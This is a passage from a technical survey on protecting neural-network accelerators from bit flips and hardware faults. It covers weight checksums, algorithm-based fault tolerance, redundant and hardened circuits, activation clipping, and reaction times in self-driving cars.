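If the weights in a group add up to 300, bit A is 1 and bit B is 0. Flipping the top bit of one weight changes the sum by 128, for instance to 428, which changes bit B to 1. The chip keeps the correct bits in its own memory and compares them whenever it fetches a group from DRAM. A secret key determines which weights are subtracted rather than added, so an attacker can't easily predict the result.

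In the tests, ten deliberately chosen flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten on average and set every weight in the damaged groups to zero. This restored accuracy to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights and 60.7% with groups of 512. With the larger groups, RADAR needed 5.6 KB of check bits and slowed simulated inference by 1.8%. A CRC on the same groups would have needed 36.4 KB and slowed inference by 9.7%. On the much smaller ResNet-20, RADAR slowed inference by 5.3%.

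RADAR is better at detecting attacks than accidental faults. Flipping a weight's second-highest bit changes the sum by 64, which alters bit B only about half the time, and the chance halves with each lower bit. Averaged over all eight bits, RADAR would detect about a quarter of random single flips. Most of the flips it missed would change the weight only slightly, but an error of 64 steps can still matter.

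*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) instead uses an 8-bit hash of each of a network's most vulnerable layers. Changing one 8-bit weight always changes this hash, and a change to several weights goes undetected with a probability of 1 in 256. The check detected every tested attack without a false alarm and took less than 1% of the inference time on an embedded GPU. It covers only the selected layers, so it would miss a particle strike in any other layer.

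Language models have so many weights that Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, test the model's behaviour instead of hashing it. After each answer, the model also processes a fixed test text, and the software compares the numbers from its last layer with stored ones. They injected 500,000 single bit flips into each of ten models. The table gives the share of flips detected in four of them, with the extra running time in brackets:

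| Model | Test text of 1 token | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 mini, INT8 | 34.8% (0.5%) | 99.8% (1.4%) | 99.9% (4.5%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 47.6% (0.5%) | 96.6% (7.7%) | 98.9% (28.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 18.9% (0.5%) | 93.6% (4.0%) | 98.1% (17.0%) |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 24.3% (0.4%) | 91.1% (1.0%) | 97.7% (3.5%) |

The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and didn't measurably worsen the models' predictions of ordinary text. But the comparison must be exact, so the operator would have to run the test under identical conditions every time, or rounding differences could cause false alarms. LM-Fix also can't detect a soft error in the arithmetic that produces an answer, because the error is usually gone by the time the test text runs.

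Other designs check data on its way into the accelerator. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides a keyed check in the lowest bits of each small block of weights. The accelerator may start calculating with a block once the checks for that block and the next one have passed, but the results can't leave the chip until a longer code for the whole segment has matched. In simulations, reading the weights of a small language model took 0.41% longer, compared with 1.95% for a design that stores its codes separately. Changing the low bits made the model's text predictions less than 0.4% worse on average. SILK also covers activations and the intermediate results that a language model keeps between tokens.

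Intermediate results such as KV-cache blocks have no signed original, so the system has to create a check value as soon as it has calculated them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes storing a hash with each block and checking it before the system reuses the block for another request. According to the paper, a fast, non-cryptographic hash is sufficient because a memory fault changes only a few bits. This reasoning doesn't extend to privileged software that can write arbitrary data.

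### Restoring a clean copy

When a check finds a wrong weight, the system has to repair or replace it. HASHTAG recommends discarding the loaded model and reloading it from its source. This also removes damage that the check missed, but the network is unavailable during the reload, so a fail-operational system needs a backup. RADAR sets the affected group of weights to zero, which is much faster. However, the resulting network has different weights from the one the manufacturer tested, so this method makes most sense as a stopgap during the reload.

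LM-Fix can restore the exact values. It finds the damaged layer, narrows the error down to rows and columns, and calculates the original weights from stored reference data by solving linear equations. The method can repair up to 50 weights per layer, needs 1.9 to 5% more memory, and was over 100 times as fast as reloading the model.

Correcting weights automatically inside the chip is riskier. Rahaman and colleagues built a hardware version of their keyed check for a small image classifier. It detected every single flip and added 0.41% to the chip's area, but it only raises an alarm, and software has to do the repair. A version that corrected errors itself needed a buffer as large as the whole weight file. In blocks with more errors than the code could correct, it silently made a wrong correction 44 to 47% of the time.

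### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Huang and Abraham introduced in 1984, detects mistakes by the multipliers. It calculates the sums of a matrix product in a second way. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

where a semicolon starts a new row. In a network, A could hold activations and B weights. Their product is

C = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these two sums by B predicts the column sums of C:

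4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

The columns of C do add up to 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. The rows work the same way. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives the row sums of C, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

Now suppose that a fault turns 50 into 58:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum found | Row sum predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
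| Row 2 | 43 | 58 | 101 | 93 |
| Column sum found | 62 | 80 | | |
| Column sum predicted | 62 | 72 | | |

Column 2 and row 2 are both too large by 8, so the error is where they cross, and subtracting 8 restores the 50.

Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, describe another way to find the column, using a second row sum in which each number is multiplied by its column number. For row 2, the predicted value is 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, which the chip again calculates from A and B. The damaged row gives 43 + 2 × 58 = 159, a difference of 16. Dividing this by 8, the difference between the ordinary row sums, gives 2, so the error is in column 2.

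This repair method works only if each row has at most one wrong number, which isn't the case for the block-shaped errors that Coelho and colleagues found in small TPUs. The checksums would usually still detect these errors, but the chip should then repeat the calculation instead of trying to correct individual numbers.

### Rounding and the errors it hides

With whole numbers, the two ways of calculating a sum agree exactly, so an INT8 accelerator that checks its 32-bit sums before rounding them can treat any difference as a fault. Floating-point checks need a tolerance because the chip rounds at different points in the two calculations, which makes even fault-free results differ slightly.

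The classical formula sets the tolerance to K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative rounding step of the number format. It is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, get 32 for BF16:

4,096 × 0.0078125 = 32

In BF16, K × u is thousands of times too large for the formula to be valid, whereas in FP32 it is only about 0.0005. The researchers tried the check in BF16 anyway, but it raised false alarms on healthy machines, so they used FP32 instead.

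Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, chose the BF16 tolerance by experiment. He ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Nvidia T4 GPU and measured how far the row sums differed. From the largest differences he estimated a tolerance that should cause one false alarm in a million multiplications. It was about 3.14 millionths of the total that a row would reach if every product in it counted as positive. His matrices contained random numbers between −1 and 1, so this total was about 4.2 million, and the tolerance was

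4,200,000 × 0.00000314 = about 13

An error of 10 in one number in the product would pass the check, even though that is almost half the typical magnitude of about 21.

Khosla then flipped single bits in the finished product:

| Flipped BF16 bit | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Sign | 78% |
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% |
| Upper four fraction bits | 5% |
| Lower three fraction bits | 0% |

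The check detected 76% of the exponent flips overall, below the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. When an exponent flip makes a number smaller, the resulting error can stay within the tolerance, so the check misses it. Infinite results need a separate test. Khosla's first analysis compared them with the tolerance as if they were ordinary numbers and wrongly counted them as undetected.

V-ABFT sets the tolerance from the average, largest and smallest values in the matrices, so it adapts to each calculation. It raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per set-up and detected all flips in the top four exponent bits, but only 0 to 20% of flips in the lowest one. For BF16 matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 with entries between 0 and 1, the tolerance was still about 8,860, although the actual rounding difference was about 56. A typical entry in the product is 512, so a single entry could be wrong by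 17 times its value without raising an alarm. An older method that Gao and colleagues tested had a tolerance of 237,000.

Changing when the check runs can help more than improving its formula. Most accelerators add up BF16 products in FP32 and round only the final result. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking before this rounding makes the test about 1,000 times as sensitive. The check then has to run inside the multiplication program, because the FP32 sums are no longer available after that program finishes.

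Real defects can be harder to detect than these bit flips. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues ran ABFT in FP32 on 15 machines known to produce silent corruption, and it raised an alarm on only one. They attribute this to errors small enough to be mistaken for rounding. Such small errors may do little harm in one inference, but an operator can't rely on ABFT alone to find defective chips.

### The cost for convolutions and attention

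For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, checking the row sums takes less than 0.1% as many operations as the multiplication. Moving data and waiting for the comparison take much longer than this extra arithmetic. In Gao and colleagues' complete system on Huawei's Ascend 910B, error detection and correction added 11.98% to the running time on average. They put the overhead of running everything twice at over 200%.

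ABFT also works for convolutions, which consist of the same multiplications and additions. Besides the layer's usual filters (its small sets of weights), the chip can apply one more whose weights are the sums of all the others. At every position, its output must equal the sum of the other outputs, provided that the chip compares them before applying ReLU. In a layer with 64 filters, this adds

1 ÷ 64 = 1.6%

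to the multiplications, and in a layer with 256 filters only 0.4%. The chip still has to add up and compare the outputs, so the real slowdown will be larger. Many accelerators carry out convolutions as matrix products, and for them the 12% from the Ascend chip is a more realistic guide.

Attention is harder to protect. It multiplies three matrices, called queries, keys and values, and applies a non-linear step called softmax between the two multiplications. Checking each multiplication separately leaves softmax unprotected. Recent designs deal with this in different ways:

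| Design | What it protects | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-ABFT (2025) | Attention including softmax, on a dedicated chip | 5.3% more area, under 1.9% more energy |
| FT-Transformer (2025) | Attention including softmax, on a GPU | 13.9% more time on average |
| TrainSDC (2026) | Most calculations during training | 1.65 to 6.76% more time |

*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents Flash-ABFT, which uses a single checksum for the whole attention calculation. *FT-Transformer* (2025) combines checksums for the multiplications and exponentials with limits on the values in the remaining steps. In simulations of complete transformer models, detecting errors increased running time by 4.7% and correcting them increased it by 9.1%.

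*TrainSDC* repeats the calculation of the queries and keys and compares short fingerprints of the results. Both runs perform the same operations in the same order, so their results should match exactly and the comparison needs no tolerance. The method targets initially small errors that have a lasting effect. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the training error at first but caused the largest deviations by the end of training. Like any repeated calculation, the method can miss a permanent defect.

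### A weight that was already wrong

ABFT checks whether the chip multiplied its inputs correctly, not whether those inputs were right. Suppose a bit flip in memory had changed the 8 in B to 12 before the calculation began:

B = [5 6; 7 12]

C = [19 30; 43 66]

The second column should contain 22 and 50. But the predicted sum for this column also uses the wrong weight:

4 × 6 + 6 × 12 = 96

and 30 + 66 = 96. The row checks pass too, because B's second row now adds up to 19, which gives the predictions 1 × 11 + 2 × 19 = 49 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 19 = 109. Both match the wrong product. Even an exact check without any tolerance would accept it.

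The manufacturer can catch such errors by calculating the weights' row sums once, while the weights are known to be correct, and storing the sums with the model. The original row sums of B were 11 and 15, so the rows of C should sum to 41 and 93. The damaged calculation gives 49 and 109, so both row checks fail. The remedy is to reload the weights. In floating-point formats, the tolerance still hides small weight errors. An attacker who can rewrite the weights may also be able to rewrite the stored sums, so the sums, like a hash, need to be signed or kept where the attacker can't write.

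## Redundant hardware, hardened circuits and limits on values

Checksums can verify stored weights and matrix products, but they don't cover the control logic that routes numbers to the multipliers or the circuits that apply the activation function and move the results. Designers can protect these parts by building redundant copies, using circuits that are more resistant to faults, or checking whether the results are plausible.

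### Two copies and three copies

In duplication with comparison, two copies of a circuit do the same work and a small checker compares their results. A difference reveals an error but not which copy made it, so the system has to repeat the work or stop. In lockstep, the strictest version, the copies go through the same steps together and the checker compares them continuously, so it finds an error before much of the calculation depends on it.

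If each copy has a 99% chance of giving the right result, both are right in 0.99², or 98.01%, of cases. The checker therefore raises an alarm in almost 2% of cases, about twice as often as a single copy would be wrong. Duplication replaces silent errors with a larger number of interruptions. This suits a driver monitor, which can switch itself off, but not a driverless car at motorway speed.

Triplication adds a third copy and a voter that passes on the majority result, so the system can keep working after an error. If R is the chance that one copy is right, all three are right with probability R³, and exactly two are right with probability 3R²(1 − R). Either outcome gives a correct majority, and the sum is

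R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

For R = 0.99 this gives

3 × 0.9801 − 2 × 0.970299 = 0.9997

The chance of a wrong result falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. Better copies gain more from triplication, and bad copies gain nothing:

| One copy is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 |
| 0.999 | 0.999997 |

The formula does not account for voter failures. If the voter also worked correctly only 99% of the time, the system would be right 98.97% of the time (0.99 × 0.9997), slightly less often than a single copy. Triplication therefore makes sense only if the voter is much simpler, and thus much more reliable, than the circuits it compares.

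### When the copies fail together

The formula also assumes that the copies fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one fault affects several copies at once. Suppose two processors run the same network in lockstep and read its weights from one shared memory, where an undetected error has changed a weight from 0.5 to 32,768. Both processors use the wrong weight and get the same wrong answer, so the checker finds no difference. Adding a third processor that reads the same memory would not help, because all three would agree on the wrong answer.

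Extra copies give limited protection if even a small share of errors affects every copy at once. Suppose each of three copies is wrong once in 10,000 cases, and 1% of its errors have a cause that affects all three. Independent errors then make the vote fail in about 3 of every 100 million cases, and common causes make it fail in 100. Adding a fourth or fifth copy would reduce only the failures from independent errors. Likewise, if a chip has 100 FIT of silent errors and 1% of them have a common cause, 1 FIT remains however many copies the designer adds.

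The remedy is to make the copies differ in when they run, where they are or how they work. *Safe-NEureka*, the satellite accelerator discussed earlier, separates its copies in time by running one half of its array one clock cycle behind the other. A voltage dip can still disturb both halves, but it hits them at different steps of the calculation, so it is unlikely to cause identical errors. But both halves receive their weights from a single stream, so a wrong weight that got past the ECC on that stream would affect them equally.

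Separation in space gives each copy its own chip, memory and power supply, so a particle that hits one chip does not affect the other. Separation in design makes the copies themselves different, for example by using a differently trained network or a different kind of sensor. Of the three kinds of separation, only separation in design helps if the designers made a mistake. However, two different designs rarely give exactly the same output, so the checker must tolerate small differences and may miss small errors.

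| Shared cause | Different times | Separate hardware | Different designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage dip | Usually helps | Helps if the power supplies are separate | May help |
| Flipped bit in a weight in shared memory | No help | Helps if each copy has its own memory | Helps if each design has its own weights |
| Damaged weight file that every copy loads | No help | No help | Helps if each design has its own file |
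| Badly trained network | No help | No help | Helps if the designs have different weaknesses |

### Two production driving computers

Tesla's driving computer of 2019 relies mainly on physical separation. It contains two chips, each with its own DRAM, flash storage, power supply and operating system, according to VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self-driving chip is six times more powerful*. Malik (2019) reports in *Details on Tesla's new big beefy chips* that the data feeds are also redundant and that the car's cameras are divided between two power supplies. If one supply fails, the car loses only some of its cameras.

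Each chip produces a driving plan. A small processor with two cores in lockstep then checks whether the plans match and whether it is safe to operate the steering and brakes, according to WikiChip. Lockstep makes sense here because the final check is far simpler than the two networks, so duplicating it takes little extra hardware. Tesla described the arrangement in its slides as "full redundancy at optimal cost".

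Tesla says the car can keep driving if either chip fails, according to Wccftech's *Tesla's In-House SoC Is Built On 14nm*. This is easy to arrange if the faulty chip crashes or reports an error. If a fault silently corrupts one chip's output, both chips may still deliver a complete plan, and comparing them can't show which plan is wrong. The computer would need other evidence, such as whether each plan is consistent with the previous one.

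The newer AI4 computer keeps the two-chip layout. According to Tesla's statements in TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus*, both chips run the same tasks and check each other's results. This makes comparison easy, but a badly trained network would probably make the same mistake on both chips. All these descriptions come from the manufacturer and cover the layout but not its failure rate.

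NVIDIA sells a comparable platform, DRIVE Hyperion, to other carmakers. It has two Thor chips on one board. According to NVIDIA's *In-Vehicle Computing*, these provide the computing power and redundancy for "L4" driving, in which nobody has to take over within the conditions the system is designed for. Having two chips protects against a particle strike or a defect in either one, but water or overheating could disable both. The platform also includes 14 cameras, nine radars, one lidar (a laser scanner) and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Radar and lidar work differently from cameras, so they add some separation in design.

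NVIDIA lists Thor as supporting uses up to ASIL D, but the carmaker still has to show that the complete function meets the requirements.

### Protecting only the most vulnerable blocks

A second complete accelerator doubles the chip area, which is expensive in a small embedded product. Tyagi and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to bring Arm's Ethos-U55 within the ASIL D limit they had calculated for it. They could leave each of its six main blocks unchanged, duplicate it, or replace its flip-flops with hardened ones, which need more charge or several simultaneous disturbances to change state.

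Tyagi and colleagues considered two kinds of hardened flip-flop. The first reduces upsets by 98%, but it takes up 157% more area than an ordinary flip-flop and still records voltage pulses from the surrounding logic. The second filters out these pulses and takes up only 46% more area, but it reduces upsets by only 75%. Duplication handles both upsets and pulses if the checker catches every difference, as the researchers assumed it does.

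| Protection | Extra area | Within the ASIL D limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all blocks duplicated | About 100% | Yes |
| Hardened flip-flops in every block | About 60% | Narrowly missed |
| Some blocks duplicated, others hardened | 38% or 53% | Yes |
| Lighter mixture | 15% | No |

The mixed design duplicates the decoder that reads the weights and the unit that controls the order of the calculations, the two blocks that caused the most silent corruption. Hardened flip-flops protect the multipliers and the memory controller, which is too large to be worth duplicating.

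The paper's abstract puts the overhead of this mixture at 38%, but its results section gives at least 53% for the speech network Wav2Letter, the most vulnerable of the three. Both figures are well below the overhead of full lockstep, but a designer who doesn't know which networks customers will run should plan with the higher one. The saving over lockstep also shrinks as the accelerator grows. In the version with 256 multipliers, the best solution duplicated five of the six blocks.

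This limit is only the accelerator's share, by area, of 10 FIT and covers only silent corruption from soft errors, so meeting it is not the same as obtaining an ASIL D certificate.

Li and colleagues applied the same principle to single bits. Since errors in the high exponent bits do most of the harm, the latches that hold those bits deserve the best protection. They compared three types of hardened latch:

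| Type | Size relative to a normal latch | Reduction in failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strike suppression | 1.15 | 6.3-fold |
| Redundant node | 2 | 37-fold |
| Triplicated | 3.5 | 1,000,000-fold |

Choosing the most suitable type of hardening for each latch reduced the latches' combined failure rate about 100-fold and increased latch area by about 20%. Using the redundant-node type for every latch would double the area and reduce the failure rate only 37-fold.

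An invented example shows why the mixture does better. Suppose 4 of every 100 latches cause 94% of the failures. The designer triplicates those 4, which adds 4 × 2.5 = 10 latch areas, and uses strike suppression for the other 96, which adds 96 × 0.15 = 14.4. The extra area is 24.4%. The 4 triplicated latches now cause almost no failures, and the rest cause

6% ÷ 6.3 = 0.95%

of the original number, a 105-fold reduction. The result depends on knowing which latches matter. If a later network uses another number format, the dangerous bits may be in latches with the weaker protection.

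### Redundancy that can be switched off

A satellite may use its accelerator to avoid a collision and, a minute later, to filter out cloudy photographs. The second task can tolerate an occasional error, so permanent duplication would waste half the computing power. *Safe-NEureka* therefore describes an array of 16 processing elements with a redundant mode and a fast mode. Software can switch modes when the accelerator is between jobs.

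In the redundant mode, both halves of the array calculate the same block of results, and a checker compares them before they go to memory. In the fast mode, each half works on a different block. The figures below come from a 3-by-3 convolution, with the unprotected accelerator as the baseline:

| | Fast mode | Redundant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Results per second | 5% lower | 48% lower |
| Results per unit of energy | 11% lower | 53% lower |

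The whole design is 15% larger than the unprotected one. Support for comparing the array's halves added only 6% to the computing part because most of the array already existed. The controller became 240% larger because it has three copies with voting in both modes, but it still takes up only about a tenth of the accelerator. Triplication is worthwhile there because one wrong control signal can reach every processing element. When the team injected faults into an unprotected controller, the accelerator usually skipped part of the work and delivered a wrong result. This is more dangerous than hanging, which rarely happened.

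In the redundant mode, 0.20 to 0.25% of injected faults led to an incorrect result, compared with 6.5 to 7.6% in the unprotected design, a reduction of about 96%. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the voters and the ECC circuits, which have no second copy.

After a mismatch, the accelerator recalculates only the affected block. For a layer with up to 32 input channels, this takes 90 clock cycles for a 1-by-1 convolution and 330 for a 3-by-3 one, or 0.18 and 0.66 microseconds at 500 MHz. Restarting the whole job in software takes much longer. In a simulated test, software recovery halved the accelerator's speed at about 2,000 faults per second, while the built-in recovery halved it only at about a million faults per second.

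If one half of the array has a permanent defect, such as a broken multiplier, the two results can differ each time the computation is repeated. A practical system therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts and a fallback for when it reaches that limit. *Safe-NEureka* also discusses HyCA, an earlier design in which spare units take over the work of broken processing elements for under 3% more area. HyCA finds broken elements through periodic self-tests, which are too slow to catch soft errors, so the two methods complement each other.

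### Dividing a network between devices

Some embedded computers contain two different accelerators and can run part of a network on each. Designers usually divide the layers between them to save time and energy. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, also aim to lose as little accuracy as possible when faults occur. Their method injects faults into one layer at a time, identifies the two or three most sensitive layers, and searches for a division that balances all three aims.

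The simulations covered five image classifiers on two accelerator designs. With random bit flips in 10% of the values, average accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 47.5% for a division that ignored faults. The improvement of 9.81 percentage points required 2.38% more time and 3.34% more energy on average, but SqueezeNet ran 14.8% slower.

At a fault rate of 1%, the improvement was only 0.48 to 1.26 points, and even this rate is extremely high. If 1% of all 16-bit values have one flipped bit, one bit in 1,600 is wrong. At IEC 61508's default rate for soft errors in memory, uncorrected flips would take about 71,000 years to reach that level. The method may be useful for chips that run at very low voltage to save power, but it helps little against errors from ordinary radiation.

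It is also unclear why moving a layer should protect it. Debnath and colleagues describe both accelerators as having the same fault probability and 16-bit number format. Dividing the layers between them would make more sense if one were known to be more reliable, for instance because it had ECC or hardened circuits. RAPID-DNN does not detect or repair errors and does not address permanent failures, so it could only supplement the other methods.

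### Checking and clipping activations

Errors that change a network's answer usually make some activation far too large. Li and colleagues used this to design a low-overhead detector. Before deployment, engineers run the network on typical inputs and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer. They widen this range by 10% to allow for unfamiliar inputs. During inference, any activation outside the range triggers an alarm.

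In tests with three image classifiers and three floating-point formats, the detector caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the answer. Li and colleagues also report a precision of 90.2%, but they calculate it relative to all injected faults rather than, as is usual, all alarms, so it does not mean that nine out of ten alarms concerned harmful faults. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) put the detector's false alarm rate at over 30%. They also rebuilt the detector and found that it increased computation by 74%.

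Their own method, Ranger, replaces any value above the recorded maximum with the maximum, and any value below the minimum with the minimum, then lets the network continue without raising an alarm. This is meant to turn a huge error into a moderate one that the network can tolerate. In one example, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees. With Ranger, the faulty run gave 156.91 degrees, which is close enough for steering.

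Ranger clips values after each activation function and after certain steps that follow it, such as pooling. Pooling can't produce a number larger than its inputs, so the preceding activation function's limit applies to its output too. Suppose the limit is 10 for the first layer and 1,000 for the second, and a fault during the pooling between them turns a 2 into 1,026. Ranger can reduce that value to 10 before it spreads. If Ranger clipped only after the second activation function, it would reduce the error to 1,000.

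| Networks | Faults that caused a wrong output, without Ranger | With Ranger | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% | 34-fold |
| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% | 50-fold |
| Nvidia Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% | 2.8-fold |

This is the origin of the often-quoted 3- to 50-fold improvement. Accuracy without faults stayed the same, and the extra work was 0.53% of the network's arithmetic. The average measured inference time rose 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

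The Dave network benefited least because its last step is an arctangent, which can turn a small error into a large change of angle. Chen and colleagues retrained it to output the angle directly in degrees. They also lowered the limits so that 0.1% of normal values exceeded them. The share of harmful faults then fell from 22.54% to 2.9%, but the tighter limits raised the average steering error without any fault from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, so the car steers slightly worse in normal driving in exchange for protection from rare faults.

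Clipping also handles unusual but correct values better than an alarm does. In VGG16, a large image classifier, normal activations exceeded the recorded maximum for 5 of 50,000 new images, which at thirty images a second would be once every five or six minutes. Clipping such a value rarely changes the answer, but a detector without a safety margin would interrupt the car every time. Some earlier designs set the value to zero instead, which made three of five answers wrong in a small trial with VGG16.

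### Errors inside the range

A range check has no effect on an error that stays within the limits. If a layer's activations normally lie between 0 and 10, a fault can turn 0.2 into 9, or 9 into 0, without triggering the check. Just over half of the wrong values that Tung and colleagues found in their simulated GPU were zeros, and zero lies within the normal range of almost any layer. Clipping also can't recover the original value when it brings an out-of-range value back within the limits.

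The problem is greater for 8-bit networks, which are common in cars. Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work for these networks but tested only 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that Ranger's limits matched those of the number format in 91% of the activation layers tested. An 8-bit activation can't exceed the format's limits, so Ranger almost never had anything to clip and could add little to the protection the format already gives.

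Language models pose a different difficulty because a few of their activations are normally much larger than the rest. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes a small model in which one channel reaches about 6 while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. A single range for the whole layer would have to include 6, so it would allow an error of 5 in a neighbouring channel, 25 times the normal maximum. Separate limits for each channel would help, but they need more storage and more representative data. *RangeGuard* notes that most reliability studies have dealt with image classifiers. Errors spread differently in language models, so Ranger's results need new tests before they are applied there.

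Even for image classifiers, the reported improvement depends on which faults the test includes. Chen and colleagues flipped bits in the results of calculations, using ten input images per network, and left out faults in memory and control logic. They also excluded the last layer, where clipping does not help because the values directly determine the answer. In VGG16, this layer contains only 0.0047% of the values that a fault could affect, so a designer could calculate it twice. Corrupted weights are a more serious gap, because clipping may limit their effect on each image but does not repair them.

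### How fast the system has to react

Detecting an error is useful only if the system can respond in time. ISO 26262 calls the time between a fault and a possible hazardous event the fault-tolerant time interval, and the system must both detect the fault and react within it. Software that helps a hospital read scans has time to repeat an analysis. But if a steering error makes a car drift sideways at one metre per second and the lane marking is half a metre away, the car will reach the marking in half a second.

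The first option is to calculate again. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car must process each camera frame within 33 milliseconds. YOLOv5, an object detector from 2020, needed 25.5 milliseconds per frame, which left

33 − 25.5 = 7.5 milliseconds

for all protection. Two complete runs take 51 milliseconds and miss the deadline. This rules out calculating every frame twice on the same hardware. It is a weaker argument against repeating a frame only after an alarm, because the car then loses only about one frame, and its tracking software can normally bridge that gap.

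| Reaction | What it corrects | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate one block | Soft error in the array | 0.2 to 5 millionths of a second in Safe-NEureka, for layers with up to 256 input channels |
| Repeat the whole inference | Soft error in the calculation | 25.5 milliseconds for YOLOv5 |
| Reload the weights | Corrupted weight in memory | 100 milliseconds for 100 MB at 1 GB per second |

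The last row is a calculated example. Three frames pass during such a reload, so a car needs a second computer that can drive in the meantime. It also needs one after a permanent defect.

Comparing the network's output with other sensors takes longer than on-chip checks but catches errors they miss. Suppose the camera network classifies the road as clear while the radar detects a stationary object 100 metres ahead. At 130 km/h, hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 81 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or half a second, to determine which is right. The system can process fifteen more frames in that time, but if the camera network has a corrupted weight, all fifteen may repeat the mistake. Agreement between frames should therefore not override the radar detection. But radar also picks up harmless metal objects such as signs, so a car that braked for every radar detection would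 often brake unnecessarily.

If the car can't resolve the disagreement, it can hand control to a simple controller that follows the last plan both computers accepted and brings the car to a stop. This controller needs no neural network and is small enough for engineers to check by conventional methods. It should have its own processor, memory and power supply, because otherwise the fault that stopped the main computer may stop it too. Gentle braking from 130 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes about nine seconds and 163 metres. The last accepted plan may cover only the first few seconds, after which the controller needs at least one working sensor to keep the car in its lane on a bend. Braking harder could stop the car within the planned distance, but it makes a rear-end collision more likely.
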